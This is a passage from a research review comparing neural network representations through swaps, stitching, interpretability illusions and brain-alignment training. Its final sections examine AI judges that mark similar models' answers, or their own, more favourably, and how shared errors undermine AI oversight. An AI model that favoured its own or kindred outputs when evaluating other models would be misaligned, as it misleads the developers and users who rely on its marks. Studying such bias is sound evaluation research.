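| Multi-Object | Same as the number of items | 5 |
| Same-Object | Same, with one symbol for items and responses | 5 |
| Modulo | Remainder after dividing by 4 | 1 |
| Rounding | Nearest multiple of 3 | 6 |

Grant used two-layer transformers and two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which carry a state from one symbol to the next. All of them exceeded 99.99% accuracy.

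MAS and RSA disagreed about GRUs that had learned the same task from different random seeds. In the input layer, which has one vector per symbol, behaviour transferred well but RSA was low. The low scores probably reflect a limitation of RSA more than a difference between the networks. The sample contained six different symbols, which give only 15 pairwise distances. Grant's RSA used Spearman's correlation, which compares the rankings of these distances, and if the distances are nearly equal, their ranking is mostly noise. With Pearson's correlation, the scores returned almost to their maximum.

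Comparing GRUs with transformers gives a better reason to prefer MAS. Their hidden layers looked fairly similar under RSA and CKA, but MAS was low. A GRU keeps the count in its state, whereas earlier work found that these transformers recompute it from the previous symbols at every step, so a count swapped in at one position doesn't carry over to the next. The low score therefore reflects a difference in how the models work, though it doesn't show that they encode numbers differently at any single moment.

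Stitching was more permissive than MAS. Among the Multi-Object GRUs, MAS could transfer behaviour through as few as four dimensions, but a stitch worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 map. A stitch overwrites the receiver's whole vector, so it needs only one adequate vector for each behaviour. It can also build that vector from activity the sender doesn't use, such as a neuron that tracks the count but has no effect on the sender's output. But MAS also has to change the sender's own behaviour through the coordinates it swaps. This advantage of MAS depends on keeping the shared subspace small. Grant shows that when the subspace covers every dimension, the two rotations can combine into an ordinary stitch.

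MAS can also test one variable at a time. DAS found a single count variable in the Multi-Object, Modulo and Rounding GRUs, but the count transferred less well between tasks than within them. Other GRUs learned arithmetic, which required tracking both a running total and the number of operations left. The count from a Multi-Object GRU could replace the number of operations left, but it was a poorer match for the running total, even when Grant restricted the total to the same range, 1 to 10. This is consistent with the networks having one code for counting step by step and another for arithmetic, but the evidence is only suggestive because there were so few networks per task.

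### Toxic language models and brains

Grant also tried MAS on the 1.5-billion-parameter language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Grant trained three copies further on toxic text and three on non-toxic text, each with a different random seed. Each copy then continued 1,000 snippets of text, and Grant measured how well activity from one copy could make another produce the same tokens. Toxic copies were more interchangeable with each other than with non-toxic ones. For non-toxic copies, there was no significant difference between pairings with each other and pairings with toxic ones.

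Grant suggests that such comparisons could help diagnose a new model by matching it against models already known to be toxic or safe. The result supports this only for matches with toxic models, because a close match with a non-toxic model was uninformative. The toxic copies had trained on the same texts, so they might share topics and phrases as well as toxicity. Testing toxic models trained on separate sources would help distinguish these explanations.

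For brains, the problem is that researchers can usually record activity but not replace it. Grant's version for this case, called CLMAS, uses recordings as a substitute for behaviour. Suppose a swap should give the brain a count of 3. The researcher finds a recorded vector, h_CL, from a moment when the count really was 3, and trains the rotation to bring the swapped vector close to it:

loss = ½‖h_new − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_CL)

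The total loss combines this with the behavioural loss from the system that researchers can intervene on. Grant tested the method on two GRUs, treating one as inaccessible during training. CLMAS was the best method for transferring activity into the inaccessible network, and it matched ordinary MAS in the other direction.

The test was somewhat generous, though, because Grant reported results from the training step that worked best in the inaccessible direction, a step that a researcher couldn't identify without intervening on the brain. Grant acknowledges that checking the alignment would still require stimulation, for instance with optogenetics, which controls neurons with light. CLMAS might therefore reduce how much stimulation an experiment needs, but it can't eliminate the need for it.

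### Activity the model would never produce

Swapped vectors, like the erased ones in amnesic probing, can lie outside a network's natural activity. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's natural activity for some class fills a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Take the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. The patched vector is (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is √2 × r from the centre. Some swap will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS applied to a large language model, produced activity outside the natural distribution.

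This is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activity by W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, it has no effect on anything that follows. In other cases it can be misleading. The researchers give an example with four inputs and a hidden unit that computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Natural vectors for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is inactive for all four. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the unit's value to 0.5 and makes the network output A. The edit works here only through a unit that neither class normally uses, even though it appears to confirm that this direction turns B into A.

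An edit can also look safe in one context and fail in another. In an extension of the example, the edited network answers A until a context value reaches 0.75, then switches to a third class. The context alone wouldn't cause that switch until the value reached 1.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added the loss from CLMAS to DAS, which keeps patched vectors close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this loss a small weight made the patched activity more natural without lowering IIA. In small synthetic networks, a modified version of the loss also produced rotations that worked better on classes outside their training set. Staying close to natural activity makes it less likely that a patch will activate a hidden pathway, but it's still possible.

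### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe a special case that applies directly to DAS. In this case, a layer's first coordinate varies with some feature but doesn't affect the output, while its second coordinate can affect the output but never varies. They call the first direction *disconnected* and the second *dormant*. If the layer's activity is (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B, changing A to B has no effect on the output through this layer.

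Now patch along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which combines the two. The formula is

patched B = B + (v·A − v·B) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The partial swap has made the second coordinate active, so the output can change. Copying all of A's activity would have left that coordinate at 0 and wouldn't have had this effect. A researcher who searches for directions that change the output may find v and mistakenly conclude that the layer normally carries the feature to the output, because the swap created that route.

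Makelov and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They studied sentences in which a language model has to work out which of two named people receives something. Using DAS, they found a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, even though earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. But they also used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream, the main channel that passes information between layers, and could confirm its role with other experiments.

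Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. According to Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they also argue that an explanation from DAS can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model.

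The two sides are partly answering different questions. A direction like v may be good enough for someone who wants to change a model's output, but someone who wants to know whether two models normally work in the same way needs more evidence, because a swap through v would succeed even if neither model normally used v. Comparing the partial swap with a full one, as in the example, is an easy first check. Grant acknowledges that MAS can't guarantee that it removes such extraneous activity, and uses small subspaces to limit it.

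### Many explanations can pass the same test

Even with perfectly natural activity, a perfect IIA may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested this on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wrote two different programs for XOR and searched for sets of neurons that could serve as each program's variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each program.

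They also worked in the opposite order, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR alone and then interpreting the neurons as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, which had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. In a larger set of experiments, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

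Nobody can search a large language model this way, so the numbers may not carry over. The finding still limits what we can conclude from a high IIA. A high IIA is evidence that the network can behave like a certain program under the swaps tested, but another program may fit equally well. Similarly, a successful transfer between two models shows that a shared subspace exists, but it may not be the only one or the main one.

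The problem becomes much worse when the map between network and program can be non-linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. For example, if there are finitely many inputs and each produces a different hidden vector, the map can work like a lookup table that assigns each vector whatever values the program's variables should have. After a swap, the inverse map can return a hidden vector that makes the network give the required output, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

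Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Their maps still reached 100% IIA on the task with two named people. As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient, so the complexity a map needs may be more informative than whether one exists.

Restricting the map to rotations, as Grant does, avoids this result. But a rotation can miss information that a model stores non-linearly, and there is evidence that some models store information this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between accuracy and simplicity without assuming something about how networks encode information. Running the same procedure on an untrained network is still a useful control, because if the map succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence.

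### How strong is the edit?

A failed swap is also hard to interpret, because a model can represent a concept along a direction that barely affects its output in a particular context. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, separate the reasons. Let v be a small change to a layer's activity, and let J hold the derivatives of the logits with respect to that activity, so that the logits change by about Jv. Let r be 1 for every token that expresses the concept and 0 for the rest. The change in the concept's probability is then approximately

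σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probability of each token. The first factor, *capacity*, is how much the edit affects the output at all. The last, *alignment*, is whether it raises the right tokens.

The middle factor, *responsiveness*, depends only on the context. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's tokens. Responsiveness is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only about 0.1 when q is 0.01, so an edit with the same capacity and alignment would have about a fifth of the effect in the second context.

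Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of an edit by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that a direction for a concept suppressed that concept. The best direction for promoting a concept also varied between contexts, and the best direction from one context kept at most 40% of its alignment on average in another.

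Capacity was concentrated in a small part of each layer, equivalent to a median of 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the total. CKA mostly reflects high-variance directions, which need not be among them. Linear probes also used directions outside this small part. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to high-capacity directions, steering of the models' text improved by a median of 17% to 118%, while accuracy at detecting the concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

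Comparing two edits also requires deciding when they are equally strong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. Sparse autoencoders describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and different ways of calculating the feature amounts give slightly different patches. The researchers tested whether a patch from a sentence with a plural subject could make a model prefer "are" to "is", and whether a patch from a sentence with a singular subject could make it prefer "is" to "are".

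A reference patch succeeded on 175 of 304 inputs to a Llama model. When the researchers scaled an alternative patch to the same total length as the reference, it failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and succeeded on one where the reference had failed. When they instead scaled it to change the model's output distribution by the same amount as the reference, measured by KL divergence, the two patches agreed on all 304 inputs. The average difference between their effects fell from 0.181 to 0.021 logits. The same two patches can therefore appear to disagree or agree depending on whether researchers match their length or their effect on the output distribution.

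Matching the output has an advantage because the distribution includes the two answers under test. Leaving those answers out of the matching still brought the patches closer together than no scaling for "is" and "are", but moved them further apart for "himself" and "herself". On a small set of 24 "himself" and "herself" inputs, matching the length separately at each token worked best. Zhang and colleagues treat output matching as a way to diagnose the remaining disagreement, not as proof that two patches are equivalent. The choice of scaling method is likely to matter even more between two models, since a patch of a given length may be large relative to one model's activity and small relative to the other's.

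## What happens when similarity itself is raised or lowered?

A successful swap shows that two models share something, but not whether being similar makes a model better. To find out, researchers retrain a model to be more or less similar to a chosen target, such as the human brain, and measure what else changes. The experiments on shared training data could not test this because they changed similarity only indirectly, through the overlap in data.

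### Training language models to lose brain alignment

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B to predict brain activity badly while staying good at language modelling. They used scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

During training, each model had two output heads. One predicted words, and the other was a linear map that predicted the brain scans recorded for the same text. The loss combined the two:

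L = 0.1 × L_lm + 10 × L_ba

L_lm is the usual word-prediction error. L_ba is the average of −r² over brain locations, where r is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Simply minimizing this loss would make the model more brain-like, so Merlin and Toneva put a *gradient reversal layer* between the model and the brain head, which flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the model. If w stands for the brain head's weights, θ for the model's weights and η for the step size, the updates are roughly

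w ← w − 10η ∂L_ba/∂w

θ ← θ − η ( 0.1 ∂L_lm/∂θ − 10 ∂L_ba/∂θ )

The head keeps learning to predict the scans from whatever information is left, and the model keeps removing the information that the head relies on. The loss uses the square of r, which pushes r toward zero rather than toward negative values. A strongly negative correlation is as informative as an equally strong positive one, because a head whose predictions correlated with brain activity at −0.5 could reach 0.5 by reversing their sign.

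As a control, Merlin and Toneva trained "brain-preserving" versions with the same extra training on the text and the same adversarial procedure, but shuffled the order of the scans. The head then had no real relationship to learn, so the model had little to remove.

They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering syntax, semantics, morphology, discourse and reasoning. For each dataset, they trained a classifier to predict the answer, such as whether a sentence contained a negation, from the model's representations. They trained each classifier with six random seeds and counted one version as better only if the difference was significant.

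| Model and text | Participants with significantly lower alignment | Overall advantage of the preserving version | Areas with a significant advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | 7 | p < 0.001 | All five |
| BERT, *Moth* | 6 | p < 0.01 | Syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | 7 | p = 0.055 | None |
| GPT-2, *Moth* | 3 | Not consistent | None |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | 7 | p < 0.001 | Syntax, semantics |
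| Llama, *Moth* | 8 | p < 0.001 | Syntax, morphology |

(One number must be wrong in the last row, because the paper describes only six participants for the *Moth* stories.)

On average across the six settings, the preserving version won significantly more often. It also won more often in each of the five areas, but none of those average differences was significant. Merlin and Toneva attribute the inconsistent GPT-2 result on the *Moth* stories to the small change in alignment. That would not explain the weak result on *Harry Potter*, where GPT-2's alignment fell for as many participants as BERT's did.

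The p-values probably overstate the certainty. As in the study by Raugel and colleagues, there were too few participants for a Wilcoxon test across them to give p < 0.001, so the tests must have treated individual datasets as separate observations. But the same few fine-tuned models were evaluated on all the datasets, so one model that happened to turn out badly could perform poorly on many of them at once.

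### Did the loss of alignment cause the loss of ability?

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary to maintain linguistic competence. One problem with this inference is that they selected participants based on results measured after the treatment. They compared the models only for participants for whom the manipulation had worked, meaning that alignment fell significantly and language modelling did not differ significantly.

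Suppose that for five of ten participants, fine-tuning happens to disrupt the model badly, lowering its alignment and reducing its test score by 4 points. For the other five, nothing changes. The procedure lowers the test score by 2 points on average, but a researcher who keeps only the cases where alignment fell will report 4. The researcher may also attribute to alignment an effect that the disruption caused.

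The real bias is probably smaller. For BERT on *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants met the conditions. Even if the procedure had no effect on test performance for the other two, the average effect over all eight would still be three-quarters of the average over the six. Reporting the results for every participant would show how large the bias is.

It is harder to tell what the training removed. The tests cover all six properties, such as tense and tree depth, whose deletion from BERT's stored vectors lowered brain alignment in the study by Oota and colleagues. If grammatical information helps predict brain activity, training that removes whatever predicts brain activity will tend to remove grammatical information, and classifiers will then recover grammar less accurately from the representations. This would happen even if resembling a brain had no benefit of its own.

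*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. In five language models from the Pythia family, brain alignment during training followed formal linguistic competence, or knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. The paper concludes that formal competence drives alignment more than functional competence, the ability to use language for purposes such as reasoning. The table shows a similar pattern. The preserving version had a significant advantage in syntax in four settings, but in reasoning and discourse in only one. This comparison is rough because the benchmark has few datasets for some areas.

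The shuffled control cannot rule out this explanation, because it matches the training procedure but not the amount of information removed. A stricter control would use gradient reversal to remove information about an equally predictable target unrelated to the brain, such as the activity of another network. Researchers could then check whether test performance falls as much.

The check on language modelling is also narrow. Merlin and Toneva measured word prediction on held-out parts of the same chapter or stories, and the word-prediction loss protected performance on that kind of text. The models could have become worse at other text, including the sentences in the 200 datasets, and still passed the check. Measuring word prediction on unrelated text would test for this.

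### Why similarity is hard to set on its own

Brain alignment is a summary of many features, and a researcher can change the summary only by changing some of them. Suppose the activity of a brain area is

activity = meaning + syntax + word length + noise

where the four terms are independent and each has variance 1. A model that represents all three features can predict 3/4 of the variance. Deleting any one of them lowers this to 1/2. If the outcome is a grammar test that depends only on syntax, deleting syntax will harm performance, but deleting meaning or word length will not. All three edits set alignment to the same value, so "the effect of lowering alignment to 1/2" has no single answer. A well-defined estimand has to say how the researcher lowers it.

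*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) reports that language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Longer written words tend to have more speech sounds, so a model that represents the number of letters can predict activity in a brain area that tracks sounds. When Toneva's group removed word length from a model, it could no longer predict auditory cortex activity. Losing that alignment would presumably harm a model's grammar much less than losing alignment with language areas would.

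With gradient reversal, training determines which features are removed. The word-prediction loss penalizes removing features that help predict the next word, so a different weighting of the two losses could lower alignment by the same amount but harm different abilities. Merlin and Toneva's experiment is evidence about the effect of their procedure. Attributing that effect to alignment requires assuming that other ways of lowering alignment would have the same effect.

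Braun and colleagues showed that, in linear networks, similarity as measured by RSA can be lowered without changing any of a network's outputs. An experiment that lowered similarity this way would show no effect on the outputs.

### Training models to predict the brain better

Merlin and Toneva also trained "brain-tuned" versions to predict the scans well. These did significantly better than the preserving versions in all six settings. But the two versions differed both in whether the scans matched the text and in how they were trained, since only the preserving versions went through gradient reversal, which may have harmed them. The brain-tuned versions did significantly better overall than the original pretrained models in four of the six settings. The results for GPT-2 on *Harry Potter* are also puzzling, because tuning raised alignment significantly for only two participants, yet the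 advantage over the preserving version had p < 0.001.

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used better controls in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*. They fine-tuned three speech models (Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper), each with about 90 million parameters, to predict brain scans from audio. The scans came from eight people who had listened to 27 stories, 6.4 hours of audio in all. The researchers fine-tuned the models separately for each person on 24 of the stories and kept one for the final test.

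To find out whether the extra audio alone explained any gains, they also trained models on the same stories with other targets.

| Training target | Result |
|---|---|
| Scans from the wrong moments | Lower alignment and generally worse task performance than the original model |
| The model's original training objective | Task performance close to the original model's |
| Activity of a larger speech model | Lower alignment, with task performance equal to or better than the original model's |
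| Activity of the text models GPT-2 or Llama 2 | Better performance on two tasks |

(They report the second and fourth comparisons for Wav2vec2.0 only.)

Training with the correct scans raised alignment with language areas by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT. The models also got better at recognising speech and at identifying words, speech sounds, sentence types and the action a speaker wanted, but not consistently at recognising emotions. Training on the same audio with the original objective gave almost no gain, so the correct scans must have added something useful.

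It's less clear that the gains came from greater similarity to the brain. Brain-tuning substantially improved Whisper's task performance without significantly raising its alignment with language areas. Moussa and colleagues point to a change in what the alignment depended on. In all three models, removing low-level speech features such as sound frequencies reduced alignment with language areas by less after tuning than before. On this view, Whisper's alignment score stayed the same while its causes changed, which is possible because the score summarizes many features. A higher score therefore can't explain Whisper's better task performance.

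The brain may not be a uniquely good target either. On the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most, training Wav2vec2.0 to predict Llama 2's activity worked slightly better than brain-tuning. Moussa and colleagues take this as a sign that brain-tuning adds semantic knowledge. But one of the two tasks was to identify which of 39 speech sounds occurred in a clip, which is a questionable test of semantic knowledge. The gains from brain-tuning also shrank as the pretrained models got larger, so they may not carry over to much larger systems.

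### Training vision models on human judgements

Human judgements are cheaper to collect than brain scans. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people who had picked the odd one out of three pictures. A model solves the same task by finding the most similar pair. If S_ij is the inner product of its vectors for images i and j, its probability of choosing i and j as the pair is

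p(i, j) = exp(S_ij/τ) / ( exp(S_ij/τ) + exp(S_ik/τ) + exp(S_jk/τ) )

where τ sets how decisive the choice is. With similarities of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the three pairs get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

In a method called AligNet, the researchers first fitted a linear transformation of a strong vision model, SigLIP-So400m, to the human answers. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, where chance is 33.3% and the estimated ceiling is 66.7%. The transformed model then acted as a teacher, giving probabilities for 10 million new triplets of ImageNet pictures. The student models learned to match these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

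As a control, other students learned from the same teacher without the transformation, so they had the extra training and the teacher's knowledge but not the human judgements. The table gives the percentage agreement with people's odd-one-out choices.

| Student | Original | Control | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
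| SigLIP ViT-B, trained on images and text | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

About half of ViT-B's gain came from the teacher alone. For DINOv2, the teacher alone slightly lowered agreement, so its gain depended on the human judgements.

AligNet training also improved performance on other tasks. When models had to learn each category from a single labelled example, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results compare each model with its own earlier version, so the teacher could account for some of the gains, as it did for ViT-B's agreement with people. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the teacher model also improved after AligNet training on tests where the training and test images came from different subcategories, such as different breeds of dog.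 They suggest that the human judgements helped, because a model can't gain new knowledge just by copying itself. But the fine-tuning and those tests both used ImageNet pictures, which may also have contributed to the improvement.

Image networks can become more robust without becoming more similar to the monkey brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine image networks trained to resist adversarial attacks with recordings from V4 and IT, two visual areas of the macaque brain. The robust networks were no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary networks were, although they had become much less similar to the ordinary networks. Because the study varied robustness rather than similarity, it doesn't rule out that training a network on the monkey recordings could make it more robust.

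The method researchers use to make models more similar to people also affects how well the models do other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, one linear transformation brought models slightly closer to human judgements than another did, but left them worse at those tasks. The transformation that gave better task performance also preserved which images were each other's nearest neighbours.

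## Do AI judges favour models because they are similar?

Developers now routinely use language models to judge other models' answers. If a judge gives higher marks to models like itself, a leaderboard built on those marks will partly rank models by their similarity to the judge. The evidence for this bias was at first correlational, and researchers have since tested parts of the claim by experiment. The claim mostly concerns functional similarity, because the studies compare models' answers and not their internal activity.

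### Agreement beyond chance

Two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore introduced a measure, CAPA, that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For multiple-choice questions, c_obs is the average over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. It is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. If every question has m options, the agreement expected by chance is

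c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Suppose two models are certain of every answer, and each gets 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong, with 10 of those questions in common. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.65. If they give the same wrong answer to all 10 shared questions, they agree on 80 questions and κ is 0.42. If they give different wrong answers, they agree on 70 and κ is 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, is 0.38 in both cases because it counts any two wrong answers as agreement.

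CAPA does not adjust for the difficulty of individual questions. Suppose both models answer 50 easy questions perfectly and get 60% of 50 hard ones right, with independent errors. Their overall accuracy is again 80%, but κ is 0.15, even though their only similarity is that the same questions are hard for both.

### A judge without an answer key

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a 14-subject test, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. They calculated κ, the similarity between models, from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong, and they tended to mark more answers correct when the model was more similar to them (an average correlation of 0.84 with κ). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though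 the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Better models might be more similar to the judges and also deserve higher marks. When Goel and colleagues held multiple-choice accuracy constant, the partial correlations between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and averaged 0.53, and all nine were significant. In a regression with both variables, similarity and accuracy each predicted every judge's marks.

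Multiple-choice accuracy is a noisy measure of the quality of a free-text answer and doesn't capture length, style or clarity of reasoning, so adjusting for it leaves some confounding. For example, two models with similar fine-tuning might make the same mistakes and also write in the confident style that a judge rewards.

A bigger problem is that the judges had no answer key. A judge that would itself answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia will mark that answer correct whichever model wrote it. In the extreme case, a judge marks an answer correct exactly when it matches its own. Its mark for a model is then c_obs, and among equally accurate models, the one with the highest κ gets the highest mark. In the example with 80% accuracy, the judge would give 80% to a model that shared its wrong answers and 70% to one that did not. The real link was looser because κ and the marks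 came from different answer formats, but shared errors would still produce a correlation that survives adjustment for accuracy, even if the judges had no preference for similar models.

### Shared errors and shared developers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using the answers of 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on the Helm leaderboard. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

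They then regressed this agreement on the features of each pair. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair.

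These coefficients do not show causation. Models from one developer may share data, fine-tuning methods and starting weights, and the regression cannot separate the effects of these factors. It can also miss connections that are not public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may also agree because they have seen the same test questions.

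The link with accuracy has a further problem, because agreement is measured only on questions that both models miss, and those questions differ from pair to pair. Suppose 3 of 100 four-option questions have a wrong answer key, and every model gives the truly correct answer to them. A weak pair misses 30 questions together, including these 3, and agrees by chance on a third of the other 27, so it agrees on 12 of 30, or 40%. A strong pair misses only 6 together, including the same 3, and agrees by chance on 1 of the other 3, so it agrees on 4 of 6, or 67%. Agreement on errors then rises with accuracy even though the models agree on real mistakes only by chance.

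Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the key. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that produced it, especially related ones, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. Both biases follow from the method, because where the key is wrong, it marks matching mistakes as correct and correct answers as wrong.

### From similarity to self-preference

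Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is the extreme case of favouring similar models, because no model is more similar to the judge than the judge itself. It is also easier to study, because researchers know which answers the judge wrote.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) was an early test of whether AI judges favour their own text because they recognise it. The judges, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, compared news summaries. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition.

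As controls, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels. These models' self-recognition and self-preference scores fell on the same line, which they took as a sign that fine-tuning had not introduced a confounder. But if training on vowels can move both scores along the line, the cause may be something more general than recognition. One possibility is confidence, since fine-tuning for recognition also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference.

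The experiment also had no independent measure of which summary was better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why such a measure matters. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time. Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing the two judges with each other suggests mild self-preference by Qwen. A panel of three uninvolved models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated itself. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it matched human annotators on 74% of a sample of 100 comparisons.

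### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Even with a perfect answer key, a judge might choose its own wrong answer only because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a baseline for this:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model.
2. Record the probability that the judge prefers its own answer to the reference.
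3. Find a third model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference.
4. Record the probability that the judge prefers this answer to the reference, and subtract it from the first probability.

If a judge chooses its own wrong answer 50% of the time and another model's wrong answer 45% of the time, only 5 points can be due to authorship. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this baseline, the rate at which a judge chooses another model's wrong answers, accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, the effect reversed. On one dataset, GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries 47% of the time, 23 points less often than it chose the worse summaries of other models.

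MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was an exception, because seven of 11 judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers. Among them, the bias fell from 65.4% to 23.3% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 62.0% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-72B. The averages also hide some remaining bias on other tests. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the average reduction was 98.8%, but a judge whose bias fell below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%. This offsets judges such as Qwen2.5-72B, which kept a bias of 20 points (though on only 20 questions).

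The third model's answer had to be worse than the reference, but it could be wrong in a different way or to a different degree. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results, with more noise, when they used only answers that made the same mistake as the judge. However, the baseline cannot rule out a preference for similar models. If a judge favours answers that resemble its own, it will also favour the third model's answer when that model is similar to the judge, and the subtraction will remove this favouritism along with the effects of difficulty.

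### Recognition, wording and belief

Another approach is to disguise the answers. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, gave models long passages with multiple-choice questions and had them explain their choices. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

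| Judge | Chose the right answer, before | After | Recognised its own answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

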